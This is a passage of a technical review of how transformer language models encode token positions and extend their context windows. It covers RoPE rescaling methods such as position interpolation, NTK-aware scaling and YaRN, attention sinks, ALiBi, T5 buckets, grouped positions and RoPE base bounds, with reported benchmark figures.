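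The failure of MPT-7B is evidence against unseen rotations being the only cause. The model uses ALiBi, which penalises distance instead of using rotations. Han and colleagues measured its perplexity at about 1,100 at 8,000 tokens, and their remedy reduced it to 5.8. Distances or token counts not seen in training can evidently cause a collapse even without unseen rotations.

### Position interpolation

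If new angles are the problem, the obvious repair is to avoid producing them. Suppose a model must handle texts s times its training length. The largest distance is then sL, and its angle in channel n is ω_n sL. To bring this back to the familiar maximum of ω_n L, divide every distance by s. Since ω(r/s) = (ω/s)r, this is the same as slowing every channel:

ω_new = ω/s.

Chen and colleagues called this position interpolation, because the model now uses fractional positions between the whole numbers it trained on. A blogger known as kaiokendev published the same idea at about the same time. Chen and colleagues proved that a score at a fractional position stays close to the straight line between the scores at the two neighbouring whole positions. Their upper bound on the deviation from that line is about 600 times smaller than the available upper bound on scores beyond the training length.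 Comparing these bounds suggests that interpolation is stable but gives little information about the size of typical scores.

Experiments supported the idea. On 8,192-token passages from books, interpolation alone cut LLaMA 7B's perplexity from above 1,000 to 16.1. Another 1,000 steps of fine-tuning lowered it to 6.95, slightly better than the original model's 7.20 at 2,048 tokens. Fine-tuned versions also found a five-digit passkey at least 20 percent of the time at each distance in windows of up to 32,768 tokens, though this is a lenient standard for success. Without interpolation, 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on longer texts extended the usable window only from 2,048 to 2,560 tokens.

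Shrinking the angles also has a drawback. Every angle was back in range, but the untuned model's perplexity of 16.1 was still more than twice its perplexity at normal length. With s = 8, the fastest channel turns an eighth of a radian per token instead of one radian, so a one-token shift can change its contribution by at most 0.125, down from 0.96. Heads that trained on sharp differences between neighbouring tokens now get almost the same positional signal from those tokens.

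### NTK-aware scaling

In 2023 a Reddit user called bloc97 proposed "NTK-aware" scaling, which slows the channels unequally. The name refers to the neural tangent kernel, a theory of how networks learn, which implies that they have trouble learning fine detail from inputs without high-frequency components. Position interpolation removes those components. NTK-aware scaling instead leaves the fastest channel unchanged, slows the slowest by the full factor s, and slows the rest by amounts in between. Changing the base is enough to do this.

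Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023), in *YaRN*, give the derivation. The fastest channel has n = 0 and a frequency of 1 for any base, so it takes care of itself. The slowest has n = d/2 − 1 and a frequency of b^(−(d−2)/d). To make it s times slower, we need

b_new^((d−2)/d) = s · b^((d−2)/d),

and raising both sides to the power d/(d−2) gives

b_new = b · s^(d/(d−2)).

For s = 8, d = 128 and b = 10,000, the exponent is 128/126, or about 1.016. Eight to that power is about 8.27, so the new base is about 82,700. Multiplying the base by exactly 8 would slow the slowest channel by slightly less than a factor of 8, because that channel's exponent is a little less than one. With the new base, channel n turns 8^(n/63) times more slowly than before, so channel 0 is unchanged and channel 63 slows by exactly a factor of 8.

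As a result, the channels slightly faster than the slowest still reach angles they never reached in training. Llama 2's channel 48 turns 4.1 radians over the training length. The new base slows it by a factor of only 4.9, so over 32,768 tokens it turns 6.7 radians, completing the circle and covering every angle it missed in training. Peng and colleagues note that users therefore have to set s higher than the extension they want, and usually have to find the best value by trial and error.

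Bloc97 announced that LLaMA models could run past 8,000 tokens without fine-tuning and with little increase in perplexity. Meta raised Code Llama's base to 1,000,000 on the same principle. The first Qwen 7B used a dynamic version that recalculates s as the text grows, so that short texts keep the original frequencies.

### YaRN

Peng and colleagues replaced the smooth change of base with an explicit rule based on the number of turns a channel makes in training, ρ = ω_n L/2π. Channels with ρ below 1 never complete a turn, so they get the full slowdown and stay within their trained angles. Channels with ρ above 32 keep their original frequency, because their job is to separate nearby tokens and they have no unvisited angles. In between, the new frequency is a weighted average:

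ω_new = (1 − γ) · ω/s + γ · ω, with γ = (ρ − 1)/31.

Peng and colleagues found that limits of 1 and 32 work for the Llama family. With these limits, channels 0 to 20 in Llama 2 stay unchanged, channels 46 to 63 slow by the full factor, and the 25 channels in between slow by intermediate amounts. The table gives the factor by which each method slows five of the channels for s = 8.

| Channel n | Turns in 4,096 tokens | Position interpolation | NTK-aware | YaRN |
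|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 652 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 16 | 65 | 8 | 1.7 | 1 |
| 32 | 6.5 | 8 | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| 48 | 0.65 | 8 | 4.9 | 8 |
| 63 | 0.075 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

YaRN also divides all attention scores by a temperature t, where √(1/t) = 0.1 ln s + 1. For s = 8, √(1/t) is 1.208, so every score is multiplied by 1.208², or 1.46. A token that originally scored one point above another then gets 4.3 times its weight instead of 2.7 times. Peng and colleagues found the formula by trying different temperatures on four sizes of LLaMA and fitting a curve to the best ones. The scaling adds no computation at run time because the software can build the factor into the rotations.

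The benefit of each step is clearest in a model without fine-tuning. Peng and colleagues applied the methods to LLaMA 7B with s = 8, which should extend its context from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens, and measured perplexity on mathematical texts. The unaltered model had a perplexity of 4.05 at 2,048 tokens.

| Method, no fine-tuning | 2,048 | 8,192 | 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position interpolation | over 10 | over 10 | over 10 |
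| NTK-aware | 4.64 | 4.24 | over 10 |
| YaRN's frequencies, no temperature | 4.98 | 5.33 | 5.79 |
| YaRN | 4.37 | 3.81 | 3.33 |

Position interpolation keeps every angle in range but performs worst, so staying in range is not enough if the model has trouble telling neighbouring tokens apart. The last two rows use identical angles and differ only in temperature, which lowers perplexity from 5.79 to 3.33 at the longest length. Temperature does not encode position, so some of YaRN's success comes from sharpening attention over a larger number of tokens.

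Fine-tuning narrows these gaps. After 400 steps at s = 16, perplexity at 32,768 tokens was 3.57 with interpolation and 2.77 with YaRN, but 8.49 with the NTK-aware method, which had begun to exceed its usable range. In their largest experiment, Peng and colleagues extended Llama 2 7B to 131,072 tokens with s = 32, training on texts of only 65,536 tokens. Perplexity kept falling up to the full length, and the model averaged 99.4 percent on passkey retrieval. Passkeys are easy to find, though, so this score doesn't establish whether rescaled models retrieve well in harder tests.

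Models other than A.X K2 still use these methods. AMD raised the base to 8 million and added YaRN to extend Instella-MoE to 64,000 tokens (*Instella-MoE Technical Report*, 2026). In Mellum 2, JetBrains applied YaRN only to the layers that attend to the whole text and kept the original frequencies in the layers that see a window of recent tokens. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traces this selective approach to Google's Gemma 3, which used position interpolation, and to OLMo 3. In JetBrains's tests, the performance of a version with unchanged frequencies collapsed past 32,000 tokens. Researchers continue to adjust the ramp. *MrRoPE* (2026) reports that YaRN has markedly higher perplexity than a newer schedule in the first half of the extended window.

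### Frayed RoPE and the attention sink

In *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs*, Wertheimer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation, based on attention sinks, of what an unseen angle does inside a head, which none of the above explains.

Softmax weights must sum to one, so a head has to attend to something even when the text contains nothing relevant. In that case, trained models give most of the weight to a token whose value carries little information, usually the first token in the text, which is called the attention sink. Han and colleagues' experiments suggest that models rely heavily on it. At 16,000 tokens, their method had an average loss of 6.43 when it kept none of the first tokens, 1.03 when it kept one, and 1.02 when it kept ten.

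Wertheimer and colleagues examined how a head makes the sink its default. They recorded queries and keys in Llama 3 8B on Wikipedia text, and checked the patterns in Gemma 7B and OLMo 7B. The queries and keys formed two tight, separate clusters on roughly opposite sides of the origin. In Llama 3, a single direction accounted on average for more than 75 percent of a cluster's spread around the origin. The typical query and key have a negative dot product, so a head ignores most tokens by default. The first token's key is unusually short, so its dot product with any query is close to zero. This is higher than the negative scores of most other tokens, so the first token gets the most attention.

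Raising the scores of a few keys can take most of the weight away from the sink. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the sink scores 0 and 8,000 other keys score −10 each. The sink gets e⁰/(e⁰ + 8,000 · e⁻¹⁰), or 73 percent of the weight. If rotation raises ten of those keys to +2, the sink's share drops to about 1 percent, and the head copies information from ten tokens unrelated to the query.

Rotation does lift such keys. Each vector in a cluster turns by an angle that depends on its position, so a cluster that starts out pointing one way spreads around the origin as the text grows. Wertheimer and colleagues proved that, in the limit of long texts, rotation multiplies the stable rank of an idealised cluster, in which all vectors point in the same direction, by at least 2 and at most d. The stable rank is roughly the number of directions a cloud of points fills. Training appears to compensate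 by placing the clusters so that rotation first moves them further apart. In all three models, the average alignment between queries and keys began to rise only after the training length.

The sink's share of attention in Llama 3 followed the same pattern. It varied between heads but was stable up to 8,000 tokens, then fell sharply and kept falling towards zero. When Wertheimer and colleagues computed the same share from the vectors before rotation, it stayed roughly constant. The highest dot product between a query and any key was also stable before rotation, but rose steadily with length after it.

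This gives the unseen-angle account a mechanism, and it fits the rise in maximum scores that Han and colleagues saw in Llama 2. But the evidence is mostly correlational. The sink fails at the same context length as the model. The masking experiment on the original LLaMA is also slightly hard to reconcile with this account. A key near the origin should score close to zero at any angle, so moving the first token to an unseen distance should do little harm. But that experiment kept several early tokens visible, and the others may have had keys of ordinary length.

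### RoPE-ID

Wertheimer and colleagues derive two requirements from their analysis. The clusters must stay partly separate at any text length, and any overlap must reach its maximum within the training length, so that the model learns to handle it.

RoPE-ID (the "ID" stands for "in distribution") meets the first requirement by rotating only half of each head's channels, so the clusters in the other half don't spread. It meets the second by rotating those channels quickly. Over a training length of 4,096 tokens, the slowest rotating channel completes two turns, while the fastest completes one turn every 32 tokens. RoPE-ID also uses a temperature like YaRN's to sharpen the attention scores as the text grows beyond the training length.

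To test it, they trained models of one and three billion parameters on 21 billion tokens each, in sequences of 4,096 tokens. They applied YaRN to the ordinary RoPE model after training. The RULER scores for the larger models were as follows.

| Rotation scheme | 4K | 8K | 16K |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE, base 500,000 | 46.19 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| The same frequencies on half the channels | 51.28 | 0.40 | 0.03 |
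| All channels rotate, each completing a turn | 28.02 | 14.31 | 5.14 |
| RoPE-ID without temperature | 44.86 | 37.51 | 21.95 |
| RoPE-ID | 44.86 | 43.39 | 42.00 |
| RoPE with YaRN | 43.90 | 45.09 | 40.14 |

Freeing half the channels from rotation gave the best score at the training length but didn't prevent the collapse, because the other half still contained slow channels. RoPE-ID avoided the collapse with no adjustment for length except to the temperature, but it was not clearly better than YaRN. On LongBench, a set of more natural tasks, YaRN led at 16,000 tokens in the three-billion-parameter models, by 19.63 to 17.94, and RoPE-ID led in the smaller ones. Wertheimer and colleagues later fine-tuned the smaller models to 128,000 tokens and found that RoPE-ID with YaRN's scaling beat either method alone at every length.

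### What the view predicts

If unseen angles are the whole problem, a model whose angles stay in range should retrieve from a long text as well as it does from a short one. The results for the collapse itself fit this prediction well. Ordinary RoPE scored almost zero on RULER at twice its training length, and every scheme in the table that kept its angles in range scored far higher. *Periodic and Harmonic Periodic RoPE for Length Extrapolation in LLMs* (2026) reports similar success with a scheme that reuses the same set of angles. With a training length of 768 tokens, its perplexity and passkey retrieval stayed nearly flat up to 16,000 tokens, but it also uses a sliding attention window, which limits the number of competing tokens as well as the angles.

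Training a model on unfamiliar rotations helps even when all the training texts are short. In *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning*, Mehta, Yin and Durrett (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on texts of up to 8,000 tokens, but gave the tokens position numbers drawn from a much longer range. On questions that require combining three facts from a 128,000-token text, the model scored 83.9 percent, compared with 67.2 percent after fine-tuning with YaRN and ordinary numbering.

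The view predicts that a model with no unseen rotations will do as well on long texts as on short ones, but the results contradict this. In the third row of the RULER table, every channel completes a full turn in training, so a longer text introduces no new angles. The model still lost half its score at 8,000 tokens and four-fifths at 16,000. One turn may be slightly too few, since RoPE-ID also did worse in a smaller model when its slowest channel made one turn instead of two. But even with two full turns, RoPE-ID without its temperature lost half its score at 16,000 tokens. Adding the temperature, which doesn't change any angle, recovered nearly all of that loss.

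Models also handle some angles within the trained range better than others. In one version of their method, Han and colleagues let Llama 2 attend to a few high-scoring tokens from the middle of the text and assigned them all an artificial distance. On passkey problems, the model was right 81 percent of the time when that distance was 2,048 tokens and 63 percent when it was 4,096, the edge of its training range. The steady decline of Kuaishou's models between 4,000 and 128,000 tokens is harder still to explain on this view, because no distance in that test was new to them.

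## The view that positions should be fine nearby and coarse far away

Rescaling fits a longer text into the range of angles the model saw in training, which makes neighbouring positions harder to tell apart. Other designs deliberately give up precision, but only for distant tokens. Exact order matters among nearby words because swapping two of them can change who paid whom. When a fact is fifty pages back, it rarely matters whether it appeared 20,000 or 20,001 words ago.

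Some early evidence supports this idea. In *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018) studied an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads words one at a time and carries a fixed-size memory forward. They shuffled, replaced or deleted earlier words and measured the rise in perplexity. The network used about 200 tokens of context on average, but it ignored word order beyond the last 50. An LSTM may ignore distant order only because its memory cannot hold it, so the result does not establish how much distant word order matters in language.

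### Distance buckets in T5

*Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019) introduced T5, a Google model that represents nearby positions finely and distant ones coarsely. Each attention head learns 32 numbers, one for each range of distances, or bucket, and adds the number for the matching bucket to each attention score.

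In a head that sees only earlier tokens, distances 0 to 15 have a bucket each. From 16 on, the bucket number is

16 + ⌊16 · ln(r/16) / ln 8⌋,

with a maximum of 31, according to the formula in *Functional Interpolation for Relative Positions Improves Long Context Transformers* (2023). The half-brackets mean rounding down. Some of the resulting buckets are as follows.

| Distance in tokens | Distances that share the bucket |
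|---|---|
| Each from 0 to 15 | 1 |
| 16 to 18 | 3 |
| 31 to 34 | 4 |
| 46 to 51 | 6 |
| 77 to 86 | 10 |
| 99 to 112 | 14 |
| 113 and above | All of them |

Each bucket starts about 14 percent further back than the one before, so the buckets widen roughly in proportion to distance. The last bucket covers all remaining distances, so two keys with the same content get exactly the same score at distances of 120 and 12,000.

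T5 doesn't force a head to prefer recent tokens, because training can give the last bucket a high number. *Attention Alignment and Flexible Positional Embeddings Improve Transformer Length Extrapolation* (2023) chose T5 for retrieval tasks partly for this reason, arguing that ALiBi and RoPE both favour recent tokens.

The buckets also offer a way to test the unseen-angle explanation. In a model with a training length of 512 tokens, every bucket occurs in training, so longer texts contain no new buckets. Its perplexity on Wikipedia articles fell from 19.65 at 512 tokens to 18.77 at about 1,100, but then rose to 64.94 at about 12,500. Something other than unseen positions must cause that rise, perhaps the growing number of tokens that share the last bucket.

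### ALiBi's linear penalty

Those measurements come from *Train Short, Test Long* (2021), in which Press, Smith and Lewis proposed a simpler method called ALiBi, or attention with linear biases. They removed all other position information and subtracted a penalty from each score in proportion to distance:

score = q·k/√d − m·r.

The slope m is fixed before training and differs between heads. With eight heads, the slopes are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on down to 1/256. Press and colleagues also tried learning the slopes, but those models did not handle longer texts well.

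The table shows the penalty at three slopes. The last column gives the distance within which a head puts 99 percent of its weight if all tokens match the query equally well.

| Slope | Points lost at 20 tokens | Points lost at 10,000 tokens | 99 percent of weight within |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 10 | 5,000 | 9 tokens |
| 1/16 | 1.25 | 625 | 74 tokens |
| 1/256 | 0.08 | 39 | 1,179 tokens |

Lowering a token's score by 10 multiplies its weight by e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.00005, before softmax divides by the total. Even in the head that penalizes distance least, a token 10,000 places back has its weight multiplied by about e⁻³⁹, or one part in 10¹⁷.

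A strong match in content can partly offset this. If one token's content scores ten points higher than any other token's, that token gets half of the weight in the gentlest head at a distance of about 1,140 tokens, but almost none at 10,000.

ALiBi therefore gives distant tokens little weight but still preserves their order. Moving a key one token further away lowers its score by m at any distance, so the nearer of two equally good matches always gets more weight. No rotary channel can order distances this way over an unlimited range. In the head with the smallest m, though, the nearer of two adjacent, equally good matches gets only 0.4 percent more weight.

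In 2021, Press and colleagues claimed that ALiBi let developers train a model on short texts and use it on long ones, which looked like a large advance. They trained models on 512-token passages and tested them on about 15,500 tokens. Perplexity was 406 with the sinusoidal encoding, 79 with RoPE and 18.3 with ALiBi, down from ALiBi's 19.7 at 512 tokens. A larger ALiBi model, with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 1,024-token passages and matched a sinusoidal model trained on 2,048-token passages when both read 2,048 tokens.

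### ALiBi as a window

In an appendix, Press and colleagues questioned their own result. They had cut the test text into separate passages and measured perplexity on each. The first tokens of a passage are hard to predict because little comes before them, and cutting the same text into longer passages leaves fewer such tokens. Perplexity can therefore fall as passages get longer even if the model never uses more distant context.

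To check this, they moved the passage forward one token at a time, so that every prediction had a full passage of context. ALiBi's advantage from longer texts disappeared. For the model trained on 512-token passages, perplexity was 17.98 at 512 tokens and 18.30 at 3,072. They concluded that ALiBi might not be using context beyond its training length.

In *Dissecting Transformer Length Extrapolation via The Lens of Receptive Field Analysis*, Chi, Rudnicky and colleagues (2022) compared ALiBi with attention limited to a window of recent tokens. They trained small twelve-layer models on 512-token texts and tested them on scientific papers. ALiBi's perplexity rose slightly, from 5.57 at 512 tokens to 5.94 at 2,048, and then barely changed up to 8,192, as if the additional text were not there. A window of 100 tokens gave a similarly flat curve, but at a worse perplexity of about 7.

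Both methods failed on longer texts when their view was widened. With a window of 160 tokens, perplexity rose from 6.4 at the training length to 67 at 1,024 tokens. With ALiBi slopes 64 times gentler than usual, it rose from 5.7 at 512 tokens to 96 at 4,096. Training the 160-token model on texts of 1,024 tokens instead fixed the problem. ALiBi evidently works on long texts because its penalty keeps the model from attending to most of the text. ALiBi's effective window has no sharp edge, and its size varies between heads. Attention maps in *Wavelet-based Positional Representation for Long Context* (2025) show it widening as the slope falls.

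A penalty that grows with the logarithm of distance is closer to the original idea of fine nearby and coarse far away. Going from 10 tokens back to 20 then adds about as much to the penalty as going from 1,000 back to 2,000. Chi and colleagues got such a curve by adding up the cosines of the sinusoidal encoding, a method they named Sandwich. In its gentlest head, the penalty at distance r is close to 0.825 · ln(1 + r) plus a constant, so the weight of a token 10,000 places back is multiplied by about 0.0005, which is far larger than ALiBi's e⁻³⁹.

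The gentler curve seems to help models use distant text. On scientific papers, Sandwich's perplexity fell from 5.27 at the training length of 512 to 5.02 at 2,048, while ALiBi's rose from 5.25 to 5.58. The perplexity of KERPLE, an earlier method with a learned logarithmic penalty, fell from 5.22 to 4.83. Chi and colleagues scored the same tokens at every length and varied only how much text came before them, so the gains can't come from how the text was cut into passages. By 8,192 tokens, Sandwich's perplexity had risen back to 5.28. Chi and colleagues suggest that averaging over many distant tokens cancels noise at first but eventually adds it.

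### Grouped and capped positions

Training-free methods apply the same idea to existing rotary models. Jin, Han and colleagues (2024) propose one such method, Self-Extend, in *LLM Maybe LongLM*. They argue that people answering questions about a long text rely on rough location and order, not exact word positions, so a model should need no more than that.

Self-Extend keeps exact distances within a window of w recent tokens. For anything further back, it divides each token's position by a group size G and rounds down, so that G consecutive tokens share one position. It then adds a constant, w − ⌊w/G⌋, to the grouped distances, so that they continue roughly where the window stops. The longest text that stays within familiar distances is

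(L − w) · G + w.

For Llama 2, with L = 4,096, a window of 1,024 and groups of eight would allow 25,600 tokens. A token 10,000 places back would get a distance of about 2,146, well within the training length.

The near window was necessary because when Jin and colleagues grouped all tokens, perplexity stayed stable on long texts but was a little higher than the original model's on short ones. With the window added, Llama 2's chat model had a perplexity of 8.9 on books at 4,096 tokens and 9.3 at 16,384. The unaltered model's perplexity was above 1,000 at 6,144 tokens.

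Perplexity alone doesn't show whether a model can retrieve distant information, as a test with Mistral 7B demonstrates. Perplexity stayed between 9 and 10 up to 16,384 tokens with both Self-Extend and Mistral's own sliding window, which hides everything more than 4,096 tokens back. With Self-Extend, the model found every five-digit passkey in texts of up to 24,000 tokens, at every depth, but with the sliding window it found none outside the window's range.

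Larger groups cost something. Dang, Thoppay and colleagues (2025), in *SELF*, measured Self-Extend's perplexity on one book at 16,384 tokens and got 7.27 with groups of 16, 7.50 with groups of 32 and 8.04 with groups of 64. Their alternative lets groups grow smoothly. The size of group number x is

⌊C·e^(gx) / (C + e^(gx) − 1)⌋,

where C is the largest size allowed and g sets the speed of growth. Groups start with a single token and level off near C. With C = 64, this reduced perplexity from 7.32 to 7.18 at 6,144 tokens, but made no real difference at 16,384, where most groups had reached a similar size. On LongBench summarisation tasks, SELF scored up to 6.4 percent better than Self-Extend with Llama 2 7B. With the same model on a second benchmark, LEval, it improved every task except one on understanding code.

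AdaGroPE also reuses each position more often as distance grows. It adjusts this grouping to the input's length, so a moderately long text loses less detail than a very long one. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Extending LLM Context Window with Adaptive Grouped Positional Encoding* that AdaGroPE beat other training-free methods and, on some tasks, models designed for long inputs.

ReRoPE, which RoPE's inventor Jianlin Su proposed in 2023, takes this approach furthest. It keeps exact distances up to a limit, w, and treats every token beyond that as w places away. This requires two sets of attention scores, one for each range, which considerably slows the model, according to the software documentation in UCM's *Rectified Rotary Position Embeddings*. Jin and colleagues point out that ReRoPE is Self-Extend with a group so large that it holds all the distant tokens.

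Capping affects the rotary trade-off differently from grouping. Under Self-Extend, the fast channels still turn by a full step from one distant group to the next, so a change of distance can still give the wrong key a higher score. Under ReRoPE, all distant keys get the same rotation, so their scores differ only by content. This prevents semantic reversal among distant tokens but makes the scores insensitive to those tokens' positions. Capping doesn't solve every problem with length, since Han and colleagues saw a steady decline when they capped distances without hiding any tokens.

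### Distance and fading that depend on content

All these schemes measure distance in tokens, which is often the wrong unit. "Two sentences back" may mean 15 tokens or 80. *Contextual Position Encoding* (2024) lets each head count other units. For each earlier token, the head turns the match between query and key into a gate between 0 and 1. The token's position is the sum of the gates from that token up to the current one. If the gates open only at full stops, position is measured in sentences.

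The head has a learned vector for each whole-number position and interpolates between them when the sum is fractional. The count is capped, and all positions beyond the cap are treated as the same, as in T5's last bucket, but a cap of 64 sentences reaches much further than a cap of 64 tokens. Models using this method solved counting and selective-copying tasks on which standard encodings failed.

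Forget gates make ALiBi's fading depend on the text. Lin and colleagues proposed the Forgetting Transformer in 2025, in which each token produces a gate f between 0 and 1 in each head. The score between two tokens changes by the sum of ln f over the tokens after the key, up to and including the query. If every gate were e^(−m), this would be exactly ALiBi with slope m. But a gate of 1 leaves the score unchanged, so a head can keep a passage at full strength across thousands of unimportant tokens and drop it when the topic changes. Lin and colleagues found that the Forgetting Transformer predicted long texts better than a standard transformer but did about equally well on long-context tasks, which suggests that better fading doesn't automatically improve retrieval.

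PaTH, by Yang and colleagues (2025), replaces the fixed rotation that RoPE applies for each token of distance with a matrix that depends on that token's content. The matrix has the form I − βwwᵀ, where the token determines the vector w and the number β. It can shrink, erase or reverse the key's component along w, so the combined transformation between two tokens can reflect changes such as a variable getting a new value. PaTH did better than RoPE on synthetic tests of tracking such changes and in language models of moderate size.

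Sakana AI's RePo keeps rotation but doesn't number tokens 0, 1, 2 and so on. Instead, a small network assigns each token a position, which can be any real number, based on its content. According to TechTalks' *How Sakana AI’s new technique solves the problems of long-context LLM tasks*, a trained model gave a question and its answer nearby positions even though long passages separated them. In the one-billion-parameter OLMo-2, RePo beat RoPE by more than 11 points on RULER's variable tracking, and by more than 13 points on question answering at lengths up to 16,000 tokens, four times the training length. To add RePo to an existing model, co-author Huayang Li recommends continuing pre-training on more than 50 billion tokens.

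Token-aware phase attention, or TAPA, is the most direct attempt to reduce sensitivity to distance without making distant tokens faint. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Encoding via Token-Aware Phase Attention*, split each query and key into two halves. One half produces an ordinary content score, a. The other produces a number φ that controls how distance affects it:

score = a · cos(2π · r^0.1 · φ).

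The power of 0.1 makes the encoding fine nearby and coarse far away. Increasing the distance from one token to two raises r^0.1 by 0.07, while increasing it from 10,000 to 10,001 raises it by only 0.000025. Wang and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the average score approaches zero as distance grows, but the variance of the scores does not. Distant tokens then get no bonus or penalty on average, but an individual token can still score highly.

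The TAPA experiments used seven-billion-parameter models trained on 8K texts and then briefly on 32K texts. After the 32K training, TAPA found 96 of 100 needles at 64K, while RoPE, position interpolation and YaRN found none. All four found at least 95 at 32K. The zeros are doubtful, though, because in the perplexity test before the 32K training, interpolation and unaltered RoPE gave almost identical results at every length, including about 2,280 each at 64K. Interpolation should have kept all angles within the trained range there and prevented most of the collapse, as it did for Chen and colleagues. The rescaled baselines may not have worked as intended, in which case the gap at 64K overstates TAPA's advantage.

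### What merging and fading lose

Suppose a log contains "door open" and, ten tokens later, "door closed". Someone asks much later in the text whether the door ended up open or closed. Under Self-Extend with groups of 64, the two lines usually share a position, so a head attending from the question can't distinguish their order. Under ReRoPE or T5, the same is true even if the lines are 5,000 tokens apart, as long as both are beyond the cap.

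Raffel and colleagues anticipated this problem. They accept that a single T5 layer is insensitive to position beyond 128 tokens, but argue that later layers can combine local information to track longer distances. An early layer could mark "door closed" as a change from the line ten tokens before it, just as a model can number the tapir poems as it reads them. Even if the lines are far apart, the causal mask ensures that the second line can attend only to earlier text. The model can then find the marked line by its content when it processes the question.

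This reply works only if the model records the right relation before it reads the question. A long log contains too many pairs of events to compare them all in advance. The causal mask also prevents the model from storing, at the first line, the fact that a later line replaced it. Passkey tests can't show how much this matters, because finding a single passkey doesn't require recalling the order of events. A better test would be to ask grouped and ungrouped versions of the same model which of two distant events came first, and vary the gap between the events.

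Fading distant tokens loses their content as well as their order, because a token with almost no weight contributes almost nothing. Defenders of fading reply that relevance declines with distance in ordinary language, which is the reason Dang and colleagues give for larger groups. Chi and colleagues agree that a preference for recent tokens suits human writing, but they give parity as a counterexample. To tell whether a string has an even or odd number of ones, a model needs every digit equally, however far back it is. Similarly, a definition on the first page of a contract may matter as much to the last clause as to the second.

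Layers can also relay information. In a model with twelve layers and a window of 100 tokens, a fact could travel up to 1,200 tokens. Chi and colleagues measured how strongly each earlier token affected a prediction in such a model, and more than 99 percent of the total effect came from the last 512 tokens. Relaying therefore lets the model use information from beyond the window, but not from as far back as the number of layers suggests.

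ALiBi models sometimes retrieve distant information better than the arithmetic implies. In Liu and colleagues' test, MPT-30B-Instruct did well with answers about 4,000 tokens back. With the standard slopes, even the head with the weakest distance penalty would have subtracted nearly 16 points from the attention score at that distance. Either the content match was strong enough to overcome the penalty, or the model relayed the answer through several layers.

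Learned gates avoid a fixed penalty, but they again discount text before the model has read the question. When a forget gate closes, it weakens attention to everything before that point for all later queries in that head. If the gate closes after a passage and a question 50,000 tokens later depends on that passage, the head can't reopen the gate.

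## The view that rotary encoding itself sets the limit

A small enough base removes the problem of unseen angles, because every channel completes its circle during training. *Scaling Laws of RoPE-based Extrapolation* proposed a base of 500 for this reason. Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length*, tested that base on Llama 2 7B, fine-tuning the model on texts of 32,000 tokens. Perplexity stayed low even at 128,000 tokens, but the model couldn't retrieve information from texts as short as 1,000 tokens, a quarter of its original training length. Men and colleagues call this a superficial long-context ability. Unseen angles couldn't explain the failure, so they looked for its cause in the rotation itself, which may weaken a head's preference for the right key even at angles that occurred many times in training.

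### How far a match outscores a random key

Men and colleagues asked how much the average attention score of a key similar to the query exceeds that of an unrelated key at the same distance. They treated the coordinates of queries and keys as independent random numbers with the same mean μ and standard deviation σ. They modeled a similar key as the query plus zero-mean random noise.

In a channel of frequency ω, the contribution to the score before the division by √d is

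(q₁k₁ + q₂k₂) cos(ωr) + (q₁k₂ − q₂k₁) sin(ωr).

For a similar key, the first bracket averages q₁² + q₂², which is 2σ² + 2μ². For an unrelated key it averages only 2μ². The second bracket averages zero in both cases. The similar key's average lead in this channel is therefore 2σ² cos(ωr), and adding up the channels gives

average lead = 2σ² · Σ cos(ω_n r).

At distance zero every cosine is 1, so the sum is 64 for a head with 64 channels. As distance grows, the fast channels contribute values between −1 and 1 that mostly cancel, while the slow ones still add nearly 1 each. With a base of 10,000, the sum, averaged over nearby distances, falls to about 27.5 at 100 tokens and 11.5 at 1,000. If the sum drops below zero, an unrelated key scores higher on average than a matching one.

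Men and colleagues require that the sum not be negative at any distance in the text. No neat formula gives the smallest base that meets this requirement, so they found it numerically. The table compares some of their results with the bases of actual models.

| Text length | Smallest base | A model trained at this length | Its base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 27,000 | Llama 2 7B | 10,000 |
| 8K | 84,000 | Llama 3 8B | 500,000 |
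| 32K | 640,000 | Mistral 7B v0.2 | 1,000,000 |
| 128K | 7.8 million | Kuaishou's full-attention model | 1,000,000 |
| 1M | 510 million | | |

Extending the context from 32K to 1M tokens multiplies the length by about 32 and the required base by about 800. The base has to grow faster than the text because the sum must stay positive even at distances where many fast channels happen to be negative together. A longer text contains more such distances and needs more slow channels to outweigh the negative ones.

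Kuaishou's base of one million satisfies the rule at 32K but not at 64K, where the minimum is 2.1 million. This is consistent with the steep drop in the model's RULER score between 64K and 128K, but limited training at long distances could also explain the drop.

### A model that could use only its last 500 tokens

In the paper's cleanest test, Men and colleagues trained a two-billion-parameter model from scratch on a trillion tokens, with a base of 100 and a training length of 4,096 tokens. At that base, even the slowest channel completes about seven turns over the training length, so the model encounters every angle during training. Even so, it could retrieve information from only about the most recent 500 tokens, roughly an eighth of the training length.

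They then fine-tuned the same model on 32,000-token texts. With a base of 10,000, its reach grew but stayed far below 32,000 tokens. With a base of a million, it grew further. A seven-billion-parameter model with a base of 10,000 had almost the same reach as the smaller one, so size did not make up for a small base.

Men and colleagues also tested the rule without introducing unseen angles, by extending Llama 2 to 32,000 tokens in two ways. One raised the base to five million, which keeps the sum of cosines positive throughout. The other slowed channels 44 to 63 by a factor of eight and the faster channels by less, which leaves the sum negative at 2,554 distances within the first 30,000 tokens. On a test of retrieving a number from one of many similar lines, the first version got 27 percent of questions right at 30,000 tokens and the second got none right.

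Perplexity barely reflected these retrieval failures. When Men and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 at a 32K context length with a range of bases, a base of 200,000 gave the best perplexity but very low accuracy on the same line-retrieval test. Accuracy fell sharply for bases below the predicted minimum in both Llama 2 and Baichuan2 7B.

The rule is less exact than it looks in the table. Llama 2's base is below the minimum for its training length, yet the model was useful at 4,096 tokens. For 64 channels and a base of 100, the sum first turns negative at just under 60 tokens, so the small model reached roughly eight or nine times the rule's limit. Men and colleagues expected some reach beyond the limit, because stacked layers can pass information along in steps.

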